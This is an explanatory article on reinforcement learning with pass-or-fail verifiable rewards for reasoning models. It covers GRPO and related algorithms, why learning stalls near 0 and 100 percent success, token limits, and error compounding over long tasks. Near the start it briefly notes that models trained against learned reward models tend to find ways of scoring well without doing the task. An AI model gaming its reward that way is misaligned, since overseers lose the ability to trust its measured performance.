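# Learning at the extremes of success: reinforcement learning for reasoning models near 0 and near 100 percent

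## How is a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from a set of probabilities. Ten runs on the same math problem can therefore produce ten different solutions, some of which end in the right answer. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by having a program check the answers, then raising the probability of the successful attempts and lowering that of the failed ones.

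R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the older method for training chatbots, people ranked answers and a second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* explains that RLVR replaces the reward model with a deterministic tool that marks answers right or wrong. This is cheaper and harder to cheat. Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, models tend to find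 ways of scoring well without doing the task. RLVR needs problems with checkable answers. It also needs a mixture of successes and failures, so its training signal weakens on problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Here that means the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, each containing one problem, and the policy writes several complete answers to each. An answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout, and the rollouts on one problem form a group. For R1-Zero, each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 512 rollouts. For most of the run, each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

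A verifier, which is a program or rule, then decides whether the answer is correct. In mathematics, the prompt asks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the known solution. In programming, the verifier runs the code against test cases. Proof-checking software can also serve as the verifier, as in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The result is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. Guo and colleagues added a second reward for keeping the reasoning between the required tags, but many experiments omit it. The outcome reward doesn't depend on how the rollout reached its answer, so a muddled solution earns 1 if its final number is right, and a sound one earns 0 if a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong.

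The training algorithm then turns the rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a rollout scored than a baseline, and it determines the direction and size of the change that the rollout makes to the model's parameters. Each update changes the policy slightly, and the new policy generates the next rollouts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or only 1.6 passes over its training problems, so a typical problem came up once or twice, with 16 attempts each time.

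### The update in symbols

Write x for a problem, y for a rollout, r(x, y) for its reward and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy produces y when given x. Training aims to raise J, the average reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward on a problem is simply the probability of solving it. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

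Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the change to the parameters that most quickly makes rollout y more probable, and E is an average over problems and over rollouts from the current policy. The formula therefore averages these changes, weighting each by its rollout's reward. The logarithm of a rollout's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so every token in a successful rollout gets the same weight, including the tokens of a detour that contributed nothing.

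As it stands the formula gives wrong answers a weight of zero. They affect the policy only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to 1 and whatever the right answers gain, other answers lose. Practical algorithms subtract a baseline b first:

∇J = E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Subtracting the baseline b from the reward r gives the advantage, r − b. The subtraction does not change the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own rollouts is exactly zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero. The baseline reduces the noise in an estimate made from a handful of samples. It also gives failed rollouts a negative weight, so the update pushes directly against them.

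Where does b come from? The earlier standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a separate network to predict the reward, typically one about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper option, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which uses the average reward of the group. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

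Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. There is a small wrinkle here. A baseline ought not to depend on the rollout it applies to, and the group mean includes that rollout. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless: compared with a mean over the other rollouts only, it shrinks every advantage by the factor (G − 1)/G, which a slightly higher learning rate makes up.

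The division by the standard deviation is more contentious. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that it distorts the objective by giving extra weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts got the same mark. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), keeps only the subtraction:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by the length of each rollout, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer more thinly the longer the answer is and so favours long wrong answers over short ones. In the Dr. GRPO paper's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, incorrect answers became substantially shorter under this method. However, Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that dropping the division by the standard deviation reduces the weight of problems with a few correct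 answers among many wrong ones, and the model may learn a lot from those few answers.

### Eight rollouts, two correct

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 1 and 0 with k successes out of G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433. A correct rollout's reward is 0.75 above the mean and a wrong one's is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides both differences by the standard deviation.

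| Rollouts | Reward | GRPO advantage | Dr. GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 correct | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| Each of the 6 wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |

In both columns the advantages sum to zero, and each correct rollout has three times the weight of each wrong one. The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight. If six rollouts were correct and two were wrong, the weights would be reversed, and each wrong rollout would have an advantage of −1.73.

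The division affects only how much the problem counts relative to the others in the batch, since it multiplies all eight advantages in this group by the same number. Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update on a problem equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average directions of the correct and the wrong rollouts, and that Dr. GRPO uses the standard deviation squared instead. If that difference is the same size for both groups, a group with two successes produces an update 87 percent as large as that of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 75 percent as large under Dr. GRPO. A group in which all eight rewards are equal produces no update under either method.

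### Whose text, and how far to move

On-policy data is text that the current policy wrote, and off-policy data is text from any other source, such as a person, a stronger model or an older version of the policy. In practice, on-policy data can become slightly off-policy during training. For R1-Zero, the system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions of 512 for successive updates, so the policy had already changed 15 times before it trained on the last portion. GRPO corrects for this in the same way as PPO, by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the rollout's (or token's) probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. To limit how far a single batch can move the policy, it clips that ratio to a range around 1, which Raschka illustrates with 0.8 to 1.2.

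*DeepSeekMath* contains an early comparison of training on fresh and stale text. Two runs fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. One used only answers from the starting model, and the other used answers from the model as it changed. The runs did about equally well early on, when the current and starting models still wrote similar answers, but later the run with fresh answers did clearly better.

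Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce, token by token, solutions that a person or another model has written, without a reward. It often precedes reinforcement learning. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, advises getting as much as possible out of fine-tuning before starting reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning isn't strictly necessary, since R1-Zero went straight from general pretraining to reinforcement learning. But its successor, R1, first trained on thousands of worked examples, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

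The training objective often includes two optional terms besides the reward. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The entropy bonus encourages the policy to keep its next-token probabilities spread out, so that it continues to try different outputs.

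Teams differ on whether reasoning models need a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient at 0.04, and R1-Zero set it at 0.001. The R1-Zero run also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the policy move further from its starting point. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty altogether. They argue that it was originally meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model was accurate, and that a rule that checks answers is not limited in this way.

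### Success rate and pass@k

The success rate p of a problem is the probability that one rollout on it is correct. It can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from a sample of rollouts. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 rollouts per problem. Even with that many rollouts, the standard error is about 4 percentage points when p is near 50 percent. Zero successes in 128 rollouts also doesn't establish that p is zero, because a problem with a p of 1 percent would give that result more than a quarter of the time.

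A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts is correct. For a single problem it follows from the success rate:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 25 percent, as in the example above, pass@8 is about 90 percent. At p = 1 percent, pass@8 is under 8 percent, while pass@128 is 72 percent. Pass@k suits this kind of training because a group needs at least one correct rollout to have anything to reinforce, and pass@k is the probability of that when k is the group size.

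The formula does not apply to averages over a whole benchmark. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 50 percent and an average pass@8 of 50 percent. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same average success rate, but its average pass@8 is 99.6 percent. One measure can therefore change while the other stays the same.

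### The token budget

The success rate on a problem depends on the policy and the token budget, which is the maximum length of a rollout. Generation stops when a rollout reaches this limit. The rollout then usually contains no final answer for the verifier to check, so the reward is 0, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound.

A token cap can greatly reduce accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on four reasoning benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 62.4 percent with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and 31.9 percent with a cap of 2,048, which 93.3 percent of rollouts reached. The same happens on shorter tasks at smaller caps. For one model and task in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy rose from 51.6 to 92.0 percent when the cap rose from 256 to 512 tokens, and doubling the cap again added barely a point.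 *The Coupling Tax* (2026) split results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by whether the answer fitted into 512 tokens. Of the answers that finished, 99.0 percent were correct, compared with 31.8 percent of those cut off by the cap. Some of that gap is probably because harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

Problems that look hard only because of a tight token cap affect training differently from problems the policy cannot solve at any length. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that the first kind often give little trouble, since the model can learn to compress its reasoning until it fits. The Qwen3-4B results support this. Versions of that model trained for brevity wrote about 2,000 tokens per answer and stayed within 1.4 points of the accuracy at the longer cap. To keep such problems out of their hard set, Qu and colleagues allowed rollouts of up to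 32,000 tokens when measuring difficulty. The cap also matters during training. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, the model's accuracy and answer length both jumped.

How much a token limit distorts a problem's difficulty label depends on how many rollouts hit the limit. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of truncated rollouts from 9.6 to 3.2 percent. The sets of hard problems found under the two limits overlapped by 90 percent, while the sets from two separate measurements under the same limit overlapped by 88 percent. With so few truncated rollouts, random variation in sampling changed which problems counted as hard about as much as the limit did.

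## Why does a pass-or-fail reward stop teaching near 0 and near 100 percent?

GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts on the same problem. A group whose rollouts all pass or all fail, called a zero-variance group, therefore adds nothing to the update, although it takes as much compute to generate as any other group. On very hard or very easy problems, nearly every group has zero variance.

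### How often a whole group agrees

If one rollout succeeds with probability p, then G independent rollouts all succeed with probability pᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. Equal rewards can come about in no other way, so

P(zero variance) = pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses the chance that a group contains both passes and failures and can change the policy. This is one minus the chance that the whole group passes or the whole group fails.

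| Success rate p | Zero-variance groups, G = 8 | Zero-variance groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged. Larger groups help less than they appear to in the last column. At 1 percent, doubling the group from 8 to 16 rollouts raises the chance of a mixed group from 7.7 to 14.9 percent, so the trainer still generates a little over 100 rollouts per mixed group on average. An even chance of a mixed group takes 69 rollouts for a problem at 1 percent and 693 for one at 0.1 percent.

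A training set's average success rate is a poor guide to how many groups will be wasted. The probability that a group has zero variance, pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, curves upwards, so for a given average, more groups have zero variance when the problems differ more in difficulty. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with Qwen3.5-9B on the GSM8K word problems. The average success rate at the start of training was 32.5 percent. If every problem had that rate, 56 percent of groups of two would have zero variance. The estimate from rollouts was 90 percent, because the model had never solved 57.5 percent of the problems and had always solved another 22.5 percent. Some of those problems probably have success rates that are only close to 0 or 100 percent. In a run with groups of four, 69 percent of 800 logged groups had zero variance, and in about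 four in five of those, every attempt failed.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar figure for a standard GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight, in which 59 percent of 16,882 steps produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 54 percent early in the run to 62 percent late. Verma explains that training tends to have this effect because the improving model comes to solve the easier problems every time while still never solving the hardest, which leaves fewer problems in between. In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about driving scenes, the share of zero-variance groups reached 100 percent within 500 steps. The average reward rose from −2.75 to +2.75 over the same period, so the learning signal in that run probably disappeared mostly because all the answers in a group were correct.

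### The factor p(1 − p)

Zero-variance groups are specific to methods that compare rollouts within a group, but a pass-or-fail reward also stops teaching near 0 and 100 percent in other methods. A short derivation shows why.

The success rate is the total probability of all correct rollouts. Let g₊ be the average of ∇ log π over correct rollouts, and g₋ the average over incorrect ones. The gradient of a probability π is π · ∇ log π, so summing over the correct rollouts gives

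∇p = p · g₊

The average of ∇ log π over all the policy's rollouts is zero, which is also why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged:

p · g₊ + (1 − p) · g₋ = 0

Multiplying the second equation by p and subtracting it from the first gives

∇p = p(1 − p) · (g₊ − g₋)

The difference g₊ − g₋ is the direction in parameter space that separates correct rollouts from incorrect ones. Its length depends on the model and the problem, while the factor in front, p(1 − p), depends only on the success rate p. This factor is half the probability that two rollouts on the problem get different rewards. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50 percent. It is about 25 times smaller at 1 or 99 percent, and about 250 times smaller at 0.1 or 99.9 percent.

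This factor already includes the effect of the zero-variance groups, so they are not a separate loss. Under Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, the average update over all groups, including those with zero variance, is exactly ∇p times (G − 1)/G. Only groups with both passes and failures contribute to this average. At a success rate of 1 percent, the average update is therefore small and comes from rare, comparatively large updates.

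### Can failures teach on their own?

Rearranging the second equation above gives g₋ = −p/(1 − p) · g₊. On average, a failed rollout's gradient points in the opposite direction to a correct one's, so pushing failures down should push successes up. But at a success rate of 1 percent, the average gradient over failures is only 1/99 as long as the average over successes. The gradients of individual failed rollouts point in many directions and almost cancel out.

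Nie and colleagues use this by replacing the group mean with a fixed reference. Their Sign advantage, 2r − 1, is +1 for every correct rollout and −1 for every wrong one, regardless of the rest of the group. They prove that the average update from all-fail groups then raises pass@G. The average update over all groups is 2∇p, so it has the same direction as the plain policy gradient and the same factor p(1 − p).

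In their experiments, the change made a large difference with small groups. After 200 steps on GSM8K with groups of four, accuracy rose from 25.5 percent to an average of 73.8 percent with the Sign advantage, but only to 28.4 percent with the group mean. (They call the group-mean method Dr. GRPO, but their version also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.) Most of this gap disappeared with groups of eight, where the scores were 85.8 and 81.7 percent, as the formula for zero-variance groups would lead us to expect.

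The headline gap probably overstates the difference in mathematical skill. The untrained model, which scored 25.5 percent in the main test, got 81.4 percent on a sample of 200 questions when it drew answers at random and could use up to 512 tokens. Training with groups of four had capped answers at 256 tokens. Under the longer limit, the Sign advantage led by 93.2 to 85.3 percent. Much of what the main test measured may therefore have been learning to finish within the token limit or to put the answer in the expected format. On the harder MATH-500 benchmark with groups of eight, the Sign advantage did slightly worse than the group mean, 29.3 against 32.3 percent over three runs each. It also did not improve a 2-billion-parameter model that started at 17.4 percent. Nie and colleagues attribute this to a success rate near zero on most problems, where the average over failures is of almost no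 use.

### Three ways to weight a problem

Algorithms for pass-or-fail rewards differ in how much weight they give each problem. Their average update on a problem can be written as w(p) · ∇p, where p is the model's success rate on that problem and the weight w depends only on p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that each choice of weight amounts to gradient ascent on a different increasing function of p.

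The plain policy gradient gives the gradient of the success rate p a weight of 1, so it maximizes p. GRPO divides by the reward's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a pass-or-fail reward, so its weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)) and it maximizes 2 arcsin √p. Averaging over only the correct rollouts, however many there are, gives a weight of 1/p and maximizes log p, which is the maximum-likelihood objective used in ordinary supervised training.

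Multiplying each weight by p(1 − p) gives the strength of the update that remains, as a multiple of g₊ − g₋.

| Success rate p | Plain gradient: p(1 − p) | GRPO: √(p(1 − p)) | Maximum likelihood: 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

GRPO's update also shrinks as the success rate nears 0 or 100 percent, though more slowly than the plain gradient. Kim and colleagues use this to explain why a model learns little from saturated problems, even on the rare occasions when it fails one. Maximum likelihood keeps the update from shrinking near 0 percent but does no better than the plain gradient near 100 percent.

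These weights assume very large groups. With a finite group, no weight can act on a success that the policy never sampled. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the consequence for its own method, MaxRL, which divides the reward differences by the group's mean reward and skips groups with no success. Its weight is

w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / p

where T is one less than the group size. This approaches 1/p as T grows, but it can never exceed T. With 16 rollouts at a success rate of 1 percent, the weight is 14 instead of 100. The same thing happens to GRPO, whose weight at that point works out to about 3.7 instead of 10. About 85 percent of the groups contain no success, and the rest can make up only part of the difference.

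Even so, the reweighting improved learning in experiments. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests it on ImageNet, an image-classification task where the exact likelihood gradient can be computed for comparison. With 1,000 categories, an untrained classifier is right about 0.1 percent of the time. The plain policy gradient made no meaningful progress, even with many samples per image, while MaxRL with enough samples closely tracked ordinary supervised training. On computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat the plain policy gradient with 128.

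The language-model results are less dramatic. Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on about 50,000 math problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks. The larger gain was in pass@k. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO. It also found at least one correct rollout on a larger share of the training problems, and this gap persisted as training continued.

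*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to graded rewards by giving more weight to reward levels that the policy rarely reaches. In the paper's maze experiments, the extended method learned from a starting success rate of 0.01 percent, where methods that maximize the average reward failed.

The weight GRPO gives a problem rises again as p approaches 1, so nearly solved problems count for more than they would under the plain gradient. Plyusov and colleagues counter this by multiplying the advantages by a power of the group's failure rate, which weakens the signal from nearly solved problems to preserve rarer solutions elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, this change raised average pass@256 on math benchmarks from 64.1 to 70.3 percent.

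All of these weightings have the same optimum, a policy that always answers correctly, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to the plain success rate. They accept that the choice may affect the course of training, and the experiments above suggest that this can matter a great deal when the training budget runs out long before the policy reaches the optimum. They also point out that no version of the policy gradient can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

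### A policy with a single parameter

A toy model shows how much time these factors can cost. Suppose a policy has one parameter z and solves its only problem with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from very negative to very positive. Its slope is p(1 − p), so here g₊ − g₋ is 1. Suppose also that training follows the average update, in tiny steps and without sampling noise. Then z changes at the rates in the previous table, and integrating those rates gives the time each stretch takes. One unit of time is one step at a learning rate of 1, or a hundred steps at 0.01.

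| Stretch | Plain gradient | GRPO | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 43 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 99% | 216 | 39 | 108 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 905 | 43 | 902 |

A higher learning rate would shrink every time in a column by the same factor, so the useful comparisons are within columns. With the plain gradient, the first 0.9 percentage points take about four times as long as the next 98. Under GRPO, the two stretches take about the same time. In both cases, the last stretch takes as long as the first, because the update depends on p and 1 − p in the same way. Under maximum likelihood, the first stretch is almost immediate and the last stretch takes nearly all the time.

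Learning is even slower when the starting success rate is lower. With the plain gradient, going from 0.01 to 0.1 percent takes about 9,000 units, ten times as long as going from 0.1 to 1 percent. With GRPO, the first improvement takes 137 units, about three times as long as the second.

The GRPO column underestimates the training needed because it again assumes very large groups. With 16 rollouts, the weight at the lowest success rates can't rise much above √15, or 3.9, and the first stretch takes about 240 units instead of 43. Real training is also random. A policy at 0.1 percent improves only after it samples a success, and a long wait can use up the whole training budget.

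The slow start also occurs in models other than the sigmoid. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, prove a similar result for any differentiable model, provided that the gradient of log p stays bounded. From a small starting success rate p₀, training on the plain objective takes time at least proportional to 1/p₀ to reach a fixed target. With maximum likelihood, the time grows only with log(1/p₀), if the gradient of log p also stays away from zero. They study the family of weights 1/p^q, with q between 0 and 1. The plain gradient has q = 0, maximum likelihood has q = 1, and GRPO's weight behaves like q = ½ when p is near 0.

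Giving rare matches a large weight helps the model escape faster, but it also makes the model learn wrong labels faster, since a wrong label looks just like a right answer that the model seldom gives. When Lin and Ie corrupted 20 percent of the labels in FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, maximum likelihood lost 6 to 7 points, while q = 0.75 lost less than one.

Their method can also start from far lower success rates than a pass-or-fail reward allows. On three question-answering datasets, a small Qwen3 model without instructions about the task had an estimated success rate of at most one in 100 million on every problem in the first batch. GRPO failed entirely from this cold start, but their method learned when q was high enough. It can learn without a correct rollout because it samples a line of reasoning and computes the probability that the model would write the known answer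 next. That probability is tiny but not zero, and it differs from one sample to another. This requires a reference answer whose probability the model can compute, which a unit test or a proof checker does not provide.

### Bits per rollout

A popular argument makes a similar point in the language of information theory. A pass-or-fail result can tell the learner no more than it didn't already expect. If the success rate is p, one result carries on average at most

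H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at 50 percent, about 0.08 bits at 1 percent and 0.01 bits at 0.1 percent. Supervised training instead shows the learner the right answer, which carries −log₂ p bits. For an answer to which the model gives a probability of 1 percent, that is 6.6 bits, or about 80 times as much. Above 50 percent the order reverses: at 90 percent, a pass-or-fail result carries 0.47 bits and the right answer 0.15.

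Pass-or-fail training looks even worse if every tenfold rise in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computation, as scaling laws for pretraining would suggest. A model that starts with a success rate of one in 100,000 then needs three tenfold rises to reach 1 percent, and until it gets there, each rollout provides less than a tenth of a bit of information. On this view, pretraining and fine-tuning are useful partly because they make the model succeed often enough to learn from pass-or-fail rewards.

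H(p) is only an upper bound, and an algorithm may learn much less from a result. An all-fail group shows that the problem is hard for the current policy, but GRPO makes no use of this information. H(p) also doesn't measure how useful the bits are. A verdict on a proof or a program concerns exactly the ability being trained, while many of the bits in a page of web text concern someone's word choice. And because H(p) is an average, it can be low even when a rare result is valuable. At a 1 percent success rate, each success carries 6.6 bits and provides a complete worked solution in the model's own words.

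The formula is also symmetrical, so it gives the same informativeness for a policy with a 1 percent success rate as for one with a 99 percent success rate, although the rare event is a solution at 1 percent and a mistake at 99 percent.

### A run that never scored

Verma's first serious attempt at reinforcement learning had a reward of 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the base model and the verifier gave no partial credit, so every rollout in every group failed. This made every advantage zero, so waiting longer could help only if a correct rollout turned up by luck. Verma restarted with an easier task and raised the difficulty gradually, and the reward began to rise. The book now recommends sampling a few groups before training to see whether they contain both successes and failures, and deciding in advance when to stop if they don't.

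A reward can stay at zero even when the model is able to do the task. In another of Verma's runs, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every rollout before it finished. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3 percent of rollouts hit the limit, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

A run can also look dead while the model is still learning. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with eight rollouts per problem, about 70 percent of the steps had a reward of zero and a loss of exactly zero. Verma drafted the order to stop the run, but the average reward on the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily from them. The average reward alone would not have shown whether the model was learning in any of these runs, so Verma advises logging the shares of all-fail and all-pass groups separately. All-fail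 groups call for easier problems, and all-pass groups call for harder ones.

### What still moves the weights

When every advantage in a batch is zero, the reward contributes nothing to the gradient, but other terms in the objective may still change the parameters. A KL penalty, if included, pulls the policy back towards the reference model. *EP-GRPO* notes that this penalty alone guides training on zero-variance steps, so those steps can undo a little of what the policy learned on others. The pull is zero while the policy and the reference model are identical, so the penalty has no effect in a run that has never scored. An entropy bonus acts from the first step and, with no reward to oppose it, makes the outputs more random.

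A separate reward for format can also create differences within a group whose answers are all wrong, so the policy learns to format wrong answers correctly. The parameters also keep changing after the signal stops, because Adam, the usual optimizer, follows a running average of recent gradients for a while, and weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. For these reasons, Verma warns against reading a moving loss curve as a sign of learning.

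In a typical batch, though, only some of the groups have zero variance. Some training systems discard those groups, but training on the mixed groups, which contain both passes and failures, can still raise or lower the policy's success rate on the problems that produced no signal, because the policy uses the same parameters for every problem.

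## How does going from 0 to 1 percent differ from going from 99 to 100 percent?

The formulas for the learning signal give the same value at success rates of 1 and 99 percent, but learning from a rare success differs from learning from a rare failure.

In a group of 16 rollouts, GRPO gives a lone success an advantage of +3.87 and a lone failure an advantage of −3.87. Raising the probability of the success makes a complete working solution more likely, while lowering the probability of the failure doesn't determine what the policy will write instead. This hardly matters at a 99 percent success rate, because nearly everything else the policy writes is correct, but at 1 percent most of the probability taken from a wrong answer goes to other wrong answers.

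A policy also has more to learn in going from 99 to 100 percent than from 0 to 1 percent. One dependable method is enough to solve a problem, but a policy reaches 100 percent only when it has no remaining way to fail. If the remaining 1 percent failure rate comes from 100 different mistakes, each with a probability of 0.01 percent, then each mistake occurs about once in 10,000 rollouts, and removing one raises the success rate from 99 to 99.01 percent. This is a pessimistic case, since mistakes with a common cause may disappear together.

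Progress from near zero speeds up because successes become more frequent as the policy learns from them. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one chance success, and the model then learned the problem quickly. Near 100 percent, progress slows down because the policy has fewer failures to learn from as it improves.

### What a percentage point is worth

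A success rate of 1 percent is useful if a checker can pick out the right answer. With 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92 percent. At a success rate of zero, more attempts don't help. Without a checker, a 1 percent success rate is of very little use, because somebody has to find the one right answer among 99 wrong ones.

The last percentage point matters little when a checker can identify correct answers, because with a 99 percent success rate, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 99.99 percent of the time. It matters more when many steps must all be correct and nothing catches mistakes along the way. A chain of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time when each step has a 99 percent success rate, 90 percent of the time at 99.9 percent per step, and 99 percent of the time at 99.99 percent per step.

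Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps it can string together with an overall success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

By this formula, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps if it is 99 percent accurate on each step, and 693 steps if it is 99.9 percent accurate. The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself.

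Sinha and colleagues tested long chains with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary of words and numbers, and in each turn it looks up a word and adds its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

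Reasoning models did much better. In a version with all the words in one turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, the models would make about one error in 10,000, 2,000 and 500 steps, respectively. All three would then score between 99.8 and 99.99 percent on a test of single steps and look almost equal.

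### Are the errors independent?

In models that answer without reasoning, one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this by inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. But with reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

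Reasoning models can fail more often on the same steps when the task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Some tasks had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short tasks, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long ones.

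In a follow-up experiment, most of this loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. With gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points, and the longer lists caused about half of that drop. Multiplying step accuracies measured on short tasks would therefore have overestimated success on the long ones. In the follow-up with Qwen3-8B, Zhao also supplied the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task. The error rate then returned to roughly that of a short task, so a reliable check halfway can recover much of the loss.

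The evidence on AI agents, which use tools to complete tasks, is harder to interpret. METR, a research non-profit, measures agents by time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

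If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. Toby Ord proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In February 2026 he withdrew it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on.

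Zhao objects that the data can't show this. Suppose each task has its own constant risk, high for some and low for others. The agent then succeeds on long tasks mainly when they are low-risk, so the average curve flattens as if the risk were falling, even though it stays constant within each task. METR's data can't distinguish between the two explanations because each task has only one length.

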